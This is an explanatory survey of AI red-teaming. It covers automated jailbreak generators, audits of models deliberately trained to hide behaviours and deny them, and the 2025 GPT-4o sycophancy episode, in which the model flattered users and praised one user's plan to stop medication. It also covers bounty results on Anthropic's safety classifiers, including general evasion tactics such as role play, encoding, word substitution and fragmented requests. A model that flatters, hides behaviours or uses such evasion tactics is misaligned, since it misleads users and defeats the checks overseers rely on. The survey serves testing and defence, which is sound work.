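In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) first had a language model produce a varied list of goals, such as getting the target to explain how to embezzle money. The model either invented goals from a few examples or extracted them from a public collection of attacks that people had written. Each goal came with its own yes-or-no question that a grader could answer about the target's reply. The researchers then trained one attacker to achieve all the goals.

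An attacker given different goals may still use the same trick for many of them, such as asking for a satirical opinion piece. Beutel and colleagues therefore had the attacker make several attempts at each goal and rewarded it for differing from its own earlier attempts. They removed the part of each prompt's embedding that reflected its goal and compared what remained, which they took to represent the style of the attack. The program compared each attempt with the most similar earlier one, so a near-copy of any earlier attempt reduced the reward.

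The full reward was:

success × closeness to an example × difference in style × brevity

The attacker was rewarded for staying close to an example only on its first attempt at a goal, and for using a different style only on later attempts. The examples varied with the goals, so staying close to them also kept the attacks varied. The reward terms were multiplied, so a strange prompt that failed as an attack earned nothing. If the terms had been added, such a prompt could still have outscored a successful one. The reward also included a term for brevity, because the attacker could otherwise have made its prompts look more varied by padding them with arbitrary text.

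The table shows results for attacks meant to draw unsafe answers from GPT-4 Turbo. Each difference score is an average, and 0 means that all the attacks are identical.

| Method | Overall difference | Difference in style | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker without training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Curiosity rewards | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
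| Goals, single attempt | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Goals, several attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| Goals, several attempts, reward for style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

The full method kept most of the success of ordinary reinforcement learning and produced far more varied attacks. The success rate for curiosity rewards is very uncertain because it varied widely across three training runs. Beutel and colleagues also found that prompts from the attacker trained with curiosity rewards were "fairly uniform to the human eye", despite their higher diversity score.

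The new method has a similar weakness. In this experiment, half of the success reward came from the goal's own criterion and half from OpenAI's general moderation filter. The attackers learned to satisfy the filter and largely ignored the goals. Judged by the goals' own criteria, the single-attempt version achieved its assigned goal 15% of the time, and the versions that made several attempts only 3%. The test therefore found far fewer different failures than its 654 goals would suggest.

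The goals mattered more in a second experiment, on instructions hidden in web pages and other outside text that a model reads. No general filter can recognise that a model has obeyed a hidden instruction, because the same response, such as mentioning daily exercise, may be right for one user and irrelevant for another. The experiment therefore graded attacks only by the goal's criterion. The full method succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 2% for an attacker without training. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker may learn to fool the automated grader instead of the target.

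### Grouping prompts into species

In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell replace grid cells with groups, or species, that form during the search.

The program starts with 50 prompts from four public collections of mostly harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B writes new prompts from existing ones and also serves as the target. OpenAI's moderation filter scores its answers for illicit content. Normally the program combines two prompts from the same species. If the search stalls, it takes prompts from three randomly chosen species. A species that goes seven rounds without improving stops supplying prompts.

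Shelar and Desell tried measuring how alike two prompts are by comparing their embeddings and, alternatively, by asking a model whether each prompt implies the other. They also tried two ways of forming species. In one, a prompt joined the species whose best member was close enough to it. In the other, a prompt joined through a chain of close neighbours, so two unlike prompts can end up in the same species because others link them.

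They ran each combination ten times with 2,000 prompts per run, along with a search that had no species. The typical score of the best 50 prompts was 0.80 for chains with either measure of likeness. Without chains, it was 0.69 with embeddings and 0.63 with implication, and without species it was 0.60. Scores varied so much between runs that the advantage of chains over the other method could be due to chance. In every version, the best prompts became more alike as the search went on.

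The number of species was a poor guide to success. The combination of implication and chains tied for the highest score, yet it typically ended with two species, one of which held nearly all the prompts that belonged to any species. Its best prompts were repetitive. Of 70 prompts that scored above 0.9 but belonged to no species, 34 shared the subject of one starting prompt, a way of breaking into databases. The version with embeddings and chains produced more variety, and its 21 species that scored above 0.9 covered 20 subjects. But the researchers named the subjects by reference to the 50 starting prompts, so this count is not designed to show whether the search reached a subject that those prompts lacked.

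### Agents that audit other models

All these searches need a grader built to detect a particular kind of failure. A toxicity classifier, for example, wouldn't flag a model that quietly recommends one company's products. An auditing agent is a language model that questions another model over many steps, follows up on odd answers and describes what seems wrong. Nobody has to specify the behaviour in advance, but someone still has to check whether the description is right.

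Researchers can measure how much an agent that searches for failures misses by giving it models in which they have planted flaws. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, some subtle and some overt, and trained them not to confess. They then had an agent investigate these models with different sets of tools. The most effective tools used other language models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation.

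The agent's success varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the models. It did better on models that had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents than on models that had learned it from demonstrations. Better adversarial training made the flaws even harder to find. Because the agent missed some flaws that were known to exist, a clean report on a released model could mean either that the model has no such flaw or that its flaw is harder to find. Flaws in released models usually come from ordinary training, so the results for planted flaws may not apply to them.

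*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) proposes a way to audit a model without searching for prompts. The auditor retrains a limited number of the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, on a small fixed set of prompts and answers. In controlled tests this exposed hidden behaviours, even though the auditor didn't know what triggered them and the training examples didn't closely match them. The method still needs comparison with other kinds of audit. It requires permission to retrain the model, and it can show that a behaviour exists without showing which users will encounter it.

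### Coverage inside the model

Software engineers often measure how much of a program's code their tests have run. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea to language models by measuring how much of a model's safety-related internal activity a set of test prompts triggers.

The researchers first give the model 100 known harmful prompts, spread evenly over categories of harm. As the model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers record the activations in the middle layers, subtract their average, and use principal component analysis to find the 64 directions along which the activations vary most. They treat each direction as a safety concept. In one model, the prompts that scored highest on the first direction asked for fake news and manipulated reviews, which are in two different categories in the test collection.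 Other directions corresponded to weapons and self-harm.

Any new prompt then gets a score on each direction, and six measures summarise a whole test set:

- the share of directions on which at least one prompt scores above 5;
- the share of directions that rank among the top two for at least one prompt;
- the share of intensity levels covered, with ten levels for each direction;
- the share of 32 clusters, formed from the original harmful prompts, that the test set reaches;
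- the share of pairs of directions on which a single prompt scores above 2.5 for both;
- the share of clusters with at least one prompt far from the cluster's centre.

To illustrate two of these measures, suppose two prompts score (6, 1, 3, 0) and (0, 7, 3, 1) on four directions. Two of the four directions have a score above 5, so the first measure is 50%. The first prompt covers the pair of directions 1 and 3, and the second covers 2 and 3, so the measure for pairs is 2 out of 6, or 33%. A reworded version of the first prompt that scores (6.2, 0.9, 3.1, 0) raises neither figure. A prompt that scores (6, 6, 0, 0) adds a third pair, even though the earlier prompts had already activated each of its directions separately.

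Wei and colleagues tested whether the measures increase more when the right kinds of prompts are added to a test set. They also tested older measures, which count activity in individual neurons, the model's basic computing units. The table gives average increases for three small open models when the researchers added the same number of prompts of each kind.

| Prompts added | Increase in RACC's six measures | Increase in neuron measures |
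|---|---|---|
| More harmful requests | 11.0% | 7.9% |
| Rewordings of existing prompts | 6.7% | 21.7% |
| Harmless requests | 2.7% | 43.3% |
| Successful jailbreaks | 17.9% | 12.9% |

The neuron measures rose most for harmless requests, which add nothing to a test of harmful ones. RACC can also help testers choose from a large set of candidate prompts. In one experiment, half the candidates were harmless or reworded. When RACC's combined score was used to select half of the set, 70% of the selected prompts were useful, compared with 25% for the neuron measures and about 50% expected from random choice.

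But a high score doesn't mean that testing is complete. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the original test set already scored 100%, rounded to the nearest point, for both single directions and pairs, so adding successful jailbreaks couldn't raise either figure. Individual harmless prompts can also score well. In one case study, the prompt that covered the most pairs asked how the model protects users' data from hackers.

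A larger problem for finding unknown unknowns is that the directions come from harmful prompts the researchers already have. In another test, Wei and colleagues took the 100 prompts from only two categories of harm. A test set from two other categories then scored 25% lower than one from the same two. They reasonably cite this as evidence that RACC measures the concepts they intended, but it also means that a tester who follows the score will tend to miss kinds of harm absent from the original 100 prompts. Outsiders also can't use the method on most commercial models, because it needs access to their internal activations.

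### Four meanings of "new"

These methods treat an attempt as new for different reasons, and each measure can rise without any new failure.

| What is new | Who measures it | What can raise the score without a new failure |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Hong and colleagues | Rewriting or padding a prompt |
| Meaning | Hong and colleagues; Beutel and colleagues; Shelar and Desell | Using one trick on another subject |
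| Behaviour | Sheshadri and colleagues | Describing one flaw in two ways |
| Internal activity | Wei and colleagues | Combining subjects in a harmless prompt |

In the attack on Llama 2-chat, for example, one of the 196 prompts was "if I could be a doctor, what would it be?" The model told the user that becoming a doctor was unrealistic because the user was a language model. Another prompt asked the model to describe the best time it had ever had playing college football, and it replied that college football is not a real activity. The two prompts share no words and concern different subjects, so they score as very different in wording and should also differ in meaning.

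In both replies the model thanks the user, then politely and falsely denies that an ordinary thing is possible. It did the same when the attacker asked about a Chinese cook's life and about what a child can do for a parent. The likely cause is the researchers' standing instruction to explain when a question made no sense. After the attacker found one of these replies, the other three helped show how far the fault extended but didn't reveal a new fault.

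Rewarding variety in the replies doesn't solve this. Hong and colleagues also tested an earlier method that does so, and eight of its nine sample prompts were versions of one crude question, which drew a different crude answer each time. Someone has to say what the fault is to recognise that two replies share it. The classifier gave the doctor reply a 94% probability of being toxic, but a developer who read only that number wouldn't learn that the model was rejecting ordinary questions.

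## The April 2025 GPT-4o update that users reported

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Within two days, users were complaining that it praised almost everything they wrote. Researchers call this tendency to flatter and agree with people sycophancy. OpenAI had tried the new version on some users before release, and they had liked it.

### From release to rollback

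OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account. The company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. It watched usage and feedback for the next two days, and by Sunday it had decided the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

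Some of the flattery was silly. When a user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea "has potential", according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025). Other replies could have done serious harm. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025) reports that the chatbot told a Reddit user who planned to stop taking medication, "I am so proud of you". OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

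### What each check could reveal

The update had passed OpenAI's usual checks, which fall into four groups.

| Check | What OpenAI looked at | What it could reveal about flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness on fixed sets of prompts | Only flattery that lowered one of these scores |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm that a malicious user could cause, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Little, since most people who receive flattery are not malicious |
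| Expert testing | How the model felt to experienced staff who talked to it at length | A wrong tone, but as an opinion without a score |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users given the new version | Whether people liked it |

OpenAI reserves red teaming for its most capable models and for risky new products, so it may not have red-teamed this update. None of the checks measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, discouraged it. Some OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance and how models mirror their users, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

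A test for sycophancy would not have been hard to build. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and an outside developer, Tim Duffy, had built another by the time VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* appeared.

### How the training rewarded flattery

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, with several reward signals that rate each response. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier chats) and included fresher training data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

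Invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while signals based on what users like score them 0.5 and 0.9. If one change shifts a quarter of the total weight to the users' preferences, the honest reply still scores higher, 0.725 to 0.6. If a second change shifts another quarter, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.7 to 0.65. A developer who tested each change separately would find no problem. OpenAI has not published the weights it gave its signals, so outsiders can't check how close they were to the point where a flattering reply scores higher.

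Lambert (2025) argues in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that a model trained on several rewards will always pursue the simplest one. He also quotes John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Users do both when they give thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

The A/B test had the same weakness because its measures included thumbs ratings. A model trained to get thumbs-up ratings will probably get more of them from test users whether or not its answers are good, so the test was not an independent check on the training. Testing more users would only have made OpenAI more certain that people liked the update.

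### Missing inputs, missing scores or a dismissed warning

The people in the A/B test were ordinary users making their own requests, and the failure didn't require an unusual request, since someone with a bad business idea could trigger it. Unsampled inputs therefore can't be the whole explanation.

OpenAI offers some evidence that its tests undersampled one kind of conversation. It wrote that people had started to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus for the company, so its offline tests may have contained few such conversations. It also admitted that those tests were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy, which could mean that they lacked the inputs, the scoring or both.

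OpenAI's remark that personal advice had become more common can explain a gap in the prompts its staff collected, but not a gap in the A/B test. That test sampled real use, so it must have contained more personal advice as such use grew.

A small A/B test could still have missed rarer cases, such as people about to stop taking a medicine they need. A short test also includes few people who have received months of flattery. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use changes over time. Memory also makes testing harder because the same message can draw different replies for different users. Lambert thinks it is almost impossible to cover normal use with invented test personas. These gaps could have hidden the worst consequences of the flattery, but they could not have hidden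 the flattery itself.

The failure is better diagnosed as an unmeasured behaviour. The model gave flattering replies in the A/B test, but nobody had told a grader to count them as failures, and a user who enjoyed the praise could count them as successes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the released version, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

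Some of OpenAI's expert testers had also warned that the model felt slightly off. The company considered holding the update back because of their concerns, but released it because the test users had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call". Better scoring would have helped the testers make their case, but the decision to release was a separate mistake.

The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI knew what was wrong before the release but had no measurement of it.

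In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) argues that OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over its testers. Lambert is more sympathetic, noting that new models often feel odd in ways that are hard to pin down and that researchers are used to trusting what they can measure. Judging the decision fairly would require knowing how often testers had raised vague doubts about updates that turned out well, which OpenAI didn't publish.

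### What users reported and what they didn't

OpenAI responded quickly to public complaints. By Saturday 26 April, Sam Altman, its chief executive, had admitted that the model "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). On Sunday he called the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", as quoted in Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025). OpenAI changed the system prompt that night, two days after the rollout finished. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so many people could have used the model before the fix.

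OpenAI also had earlier signs. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s ‘Annoying’ Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman* (2025) reproduces a post from 18 April, a week before the release, in which a user called ChatGPT the biggest suckup he had ever met. In March, Altman and other leaders had received emails from people who said the chatbot understood them as no person ever had, and Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's investigations team was then looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

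The people who sent those emails were not complaining. Unlike a cardholder who finds a false charge, someone who believes a chatbot's praise has no reason to report it. The users who complained in April had recognized the flattery, so they were probably in less danger from it.

This may explain why the complaints led to only a partial repair. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG. Altman's post had also implicated that version by blaming "the last couple of" updates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. They found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, though these cases don't show how much of the harm came from flattery.

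The usage figures that favoured HH were also weak evidence that it helped users. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may use it more, but either way a rise in daily use doesn't show that an update is good for people.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give its testers' impressions more weight, explain small updates publicly, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before its release.

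OpenAI published the tests that August in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of messages resembling real traffic, GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, and the two main GPT-5 models scored 0.052 and 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies less often than GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paid users.

OpenAI compared GPT-5 with the latest GPT-4o, not with the version it had withdrawn. It also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5, so the offline result may partly reflect the model learning to satisfy a similar grader. The traffic figures are better evidence because they come from a random sample of real replies, though OpenAI didn't publish the starting rate here either. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the system card, welcomes the short-term improvement but warns that training against visible flattery may eventually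 teach models to flatter in ways people don't notice.

OpenAI was slower to test for emotional reliance. In its May account, it named this as a risk of sycophancy, but the test it published results from in October did not exist when the August model was released. Commercial pressure also continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, in a message that linked to a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

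On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model that free users get, to make it briefer and less flattering. *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (Infobae, 2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that the new version made more factual errors than the previous one on all six of the company's measures. Its score on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health questions, also fell from 50.4 to 48.2. OpenAI had promised this kind of disclosure about small updates. But its release note gave no comparative results for flattery, so outsiders can't tell whether the update reduced it.

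### User complaints in 2026

OpenAI learned of another odd habit partly from its users. After GPT-5.1 was released in November 2025, people complained that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) says staff then counted the model's verbal tics and found that use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%, which they did not find especially alarming. By March 2026, some users were seeing the word in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*.

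OpenAI traced the habit of mentioning goblins and similar creatures to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality, which tended to score replies higher if they mentioned them. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, but the habit also spread to replies that didn't use it. As with the thumbs ratings, the reward encouraged behavior that no test measured.

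Anthropic had a more serious case that spring with Claude Code, its programming assistant. Users began to report in March 2026 that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to three separate changes, each of which got past the company's checks in a different way.

On 4 March, Anthropic reduced how long the model reasoned by default, to shorten waiting times. Its tests had shown that this slightly lowered the model's intelligence, which Anthropic accepted in exchange for faster responses. Users objected, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

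On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a change meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again on every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Code reviews and several kinds of test missed the bug, which appeared only in sessions that had been left idle. An unrelated change also hid it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the version that customers used. The tests had sampled almost none of the conditions that exposed the bug.

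On 16 April, Anthropic told the model to keep its final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing had found no decline, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Because the changes affected different people at different times, the complaints did not point to a single fault. At first, Anthropic couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its own staff's use reproduced the problems. Nolan's *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (2026) reported the discontent by 14 April, before the company had explained it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) puts the episode at six weeks, compared with a few days for the GPT-4o update.

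These faults affected quality rather than safety, and programmers were well placed to notice them because they can see when an assistant forgets what it was doing. Anthropic credited the users who sent reports through Claude Code's feedback command or posted specific examples its engineers could reproduce. It also said that more of its staff would use the same version as its customers.

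## Bug bounties, public challenges and jailbreak forums

The people who complained about GPT-4o and Claude Code ran into the faults while using the products. Other outsiders look for failures on purpose. Some do it through bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and others do it for fun and post what they find online. With language models, they usually look for jailbreaks.

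Anthropic has published figures for several bounties on the same family of safeguards, so readers can compare what participants missed in one round with what they found in the next.

### The private bounty of 2024

In the summer of 2024, Anthropic offered invited testers up to $15,000 for getting past Constitutional Classifiers, a safety system it had not yet released. The system was meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier checks what the user sends, and another checks the model's answer as it appears and can cut it off. Anthropic trained both on examples that a language model had written from a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, so that a recipe for mustard would pass and one for mustard gas would not. If a classifier gives a dangerous exchange a low score, nothing alerts the company. The advertising firm had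 the same problem with hate pages that its classifier rated as harmless.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest, which Anthropic ran through HackerOne, a bug bounty platform. About 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405. Of these, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Testers knew how the system was built. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and an answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Anthropic paid according to how many of the ten questions a method got answered. The main goal was to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on all or nearly all the questions in a subject.

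Over two months, the testers put in an estimated 4,720 hours and submitted 113 reports, but nobody found a universal jailbreak. Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions that met the half-detail standard. Anthropic paid out $95,000, or about $20 for each estimated hour.

The prototype was far from usable, however, because it refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic to Anthropic's chatbot. A filter that blocks that much is hard to get past, so the clean result is weak evidence of how secure a usable version would be.

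The hours and attempts also overstate how hard people tested the system. Sharma and colleagues say their estimate of hours may be too high because it relies on what participants reported. They also reran a sample of the testers' queries on a model with no safety training, and only about 16% succeeded. They think testers had changed what they were asking when they reworded questions to get past the safeguards. Most of the sampled attempts would therefore have failed whatever safeguards the system had.

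Many of the best reports succeeded by fooling the grader, a language model with a checklist of expected details, rather than getting past the classifiers. Some participants asked a milder question than the forbidden one, and others got answers so long that they happened to match many items on the checklist.

One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a fault in the surrounding software, which could release up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer. Anthropic didn't count this as a jailbreak because the classifier had worked, but a user would still have received the harmful text. A test of the classifier alone would have missed the fault.

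### A week in public

Anthropic then built a cheaper version that refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than a model without the classifiers. In a test on 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak attempts, the new version stopped more than 95% of them. No single technique in that set got the model to answer all ten test questions, which Sharma and colleagues took as a sign that the classifiers also protect against universal jailbreaks.

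On 3 February 2025, Anthropic opened a public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats, spending about 3,700 hours. The same page gives 339 as the number who passed the first question, so the count may leave out people who tried and passed none.

Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of the four, a two-person team, had a universal jailbreak, and that another had a borderline case. The most effective methods included role play, encoded text, and replacing dangerous words with harmless ones.

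The challenge began without prizes, and TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* noted criticism that the company was crowdsourcing its security work from volunteers. On the third day, Anthropic offered $10,000 for passing every level and $20,000 for doing so with a universal jailbreak. It paid the four winners a total of $55,000. All the successes came after the offer, so the money may have helped, but the extra time may have helped too.

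If Anthropic had closed the demonstration after five days, it would have had a second test with no universal jailbreak. The public result also makes the earlier one look weaker. If the private testers had faced the same odds as the public, one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, they would still have had about a 28% chance of finding none in 4,720 hours. The two systems differed, so this calculation only illustrates how little a few thousand hours without a discovery can rule out.

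Anthropic argues that the demonstration was easier to break than a real product. An automated grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to try out the instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could investigate accounts that repeatedly trigger them. Both points are fair, but a real attacker has more than seven days.

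Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic had asked for a single universal jailbreak, because a method that works on only some questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues defend the choice because making a weapon takes many steps. In their simplified model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, so the chance of getting all the answers for a ten-step process is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. But this assumes that the steps are independent, and an attacker who fails at one step can try another method or look the answer up elsewhere.

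### Later rounds, to 2026

Anthropic continued to pay for attacks as it changed the system. In May 2025, it raised the top reward to $25,000 for attacks on the classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then moved the programme to Claude Opus 4. By March 2026, the maximum was $35,000.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that these rounds exposed two systematic weaknesses in the older classifiers. They were vulnerable to harmful requests scattered in pieces through harmless text, and to disguised answers that looked innocent to a classifier that couldn't see the question. Such attacks also made the model less capable. On a test of graduate-level science, one attack cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 32% and another to 49%. Cunningham and colleagues worry about this difference because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the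 model's capability less.

Anthropic's main remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the question and answer together. This increased computation by half, so Anthropic put a classifier that needs less computation in front of it and passed on only the suspicious exchanges. In the final version, the first check reads the guarded model's internal activity. According to Anthropic, the whole system adds about 1% to the computation required, compared with 23.7% for the early 2025 version.

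The table shows how each design did in the bounties. A serious flaw is a jailbreak that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Design | Attempts | Serious flaws | Flaws per million attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for question and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
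| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, using internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The trend is encouraging, but the last rows are based on only a few discoveries. If the final design had been as weak as the one before it, testers would have found an average of 1.7 serious flaws in 198,000 attempts, and they would have found one or none about 48% of the time. The rounds also differed in their questions and rewards.

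In 1,736 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final design. Testers found one flaw in it, after 30 hours.

Bounty hunters made 569,000 attempts on the two-stage design without finding one jailbreak that got answers to every question as detailed as an unguarded model's. According to a footnote in the paper, experts working outside the bounty then found universal jailbreaks for the same system, with considerable effort and automated tools. The bounty result therefore reflected only what its participants could do for the money offered.

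### Contests on AI agents

Anthropic's early contests tested a chatbot. Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming contests, also tests agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a cash-prize contest on Gray Swan's platform. In one example, an agent in a medical setting disclosed another patient's records.

A newer series of contests covers only indirect prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, Gray Swan built the contest with government institutes in the United Kingdom and the United States and with developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It ran six times between late 2025 and August 2026. Participants tried to make agents take irreversible actions, such as deleting data, leaking private files or moving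 money. Reflection and other laboratories are also sponsoring a three-week bounty for attacks on agents in the form that customers use. Reflection, which has an interest in the bounty as a sponsor, calls it the largest and most realistic contest of its kind.

Repeating a contest, rather than testing for a single week, lets each round include the models released since the last one. A contest with several developers, unlike a private bounty on one product, can also show whether a trick that works on one company's agent works on another's.

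OpenAI is a partner in these contests. *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework* (2026), from the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, reported in July 2026 that OpenAI's ChatGPT bounty accepted reports of software bugs but still excluded jailbreaks. OpenAI may pay for jailbreaks through other programmes.

### Reusing what finders send in

Gray Swan adds entries from its contests to public benchmarks, so a developer can try old attacks on a new model. Retesting this way takes little effort and catches flaws that reappear. It is weaker evidence about new flaws, because a model may have learned to refuse the particular attacks in the collection, as the retrained model in the Rainbow Teaming experiments had.

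Anthropic reduces this problem by splitting its collection by tester. Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose work they had never used for training. Splitting by prompt could have put one tester's favourite trick in both the training data and the test. On these exchanges, the best version of the check on internal activity missed about 1.4% of attacks.

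Even so, the people who wrote those attacks were trying to beat other versions of the system. Sharma and colleagues likewise warn that the results of an earlier comparison of this kind may not be representative, because nobody had aimed attacks at the improved classifiers. A new round of human testing costs more but avoids that problem.

### Jailbreaks that people share online

People were trading jailbreaks on the internet well before companies paid for them. The best known is a prompt template called "Do Anything Now", or DAN. *Do Anything Now* (2023), a study by Shen and colleagues named after the template, collected jailbreaks in circulation and tested them on language models. The people who wrote these prompts had their own aims and were not working through a company's list of ten questions.

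*Don't Listen To Me* (2024) sorted existing jailbreak prompts into types, then had 92 people from varied fields try to write their own. The researchers used what they learned to build a prototype that generates jailbreaks automatically.

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) identified the tactics in public jailbreaks, first by hand and then with GPT-4, and compared attacks built from them with earlier automated methods on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. It also used the tactics to write a large set of training examples and measured how well models trained on those examples resisted attack. Because the tactics come from real users, they can include some that no tester had thought of, but not those that people keep to themselves.

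Findings from 2022 and 2023 describe models that developers have since replaced, and the private bounty gives some idea of how much has changed. Participants tried many methods, including DAN-style templates. Well-known universal techniques, such as "God-Mode", still worked on models without classifiers, but none of the successful reports relied on them. That result covers only one company's defences against weapons questions.

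Developers now watch the forums too. Since May 2025, Anthropic has accepted reports of universal jailbreaks related to biological threats that people find on social media or other public sites. A finder can therefore report a method that someone else invented, which helps when the inventor would rather post it publicly than report it for a reward.

### The Fable 5 shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers meant to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. According to The Decoder, nobody had found a universal jailbreak for it at that point. A well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator soon claimed to have got past the safeguards and published examples. Schneier (2026) accepted the claim in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*. Anthropic disputed it, saying that the examples did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safety systems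 (VPNCentral, *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, 2026).

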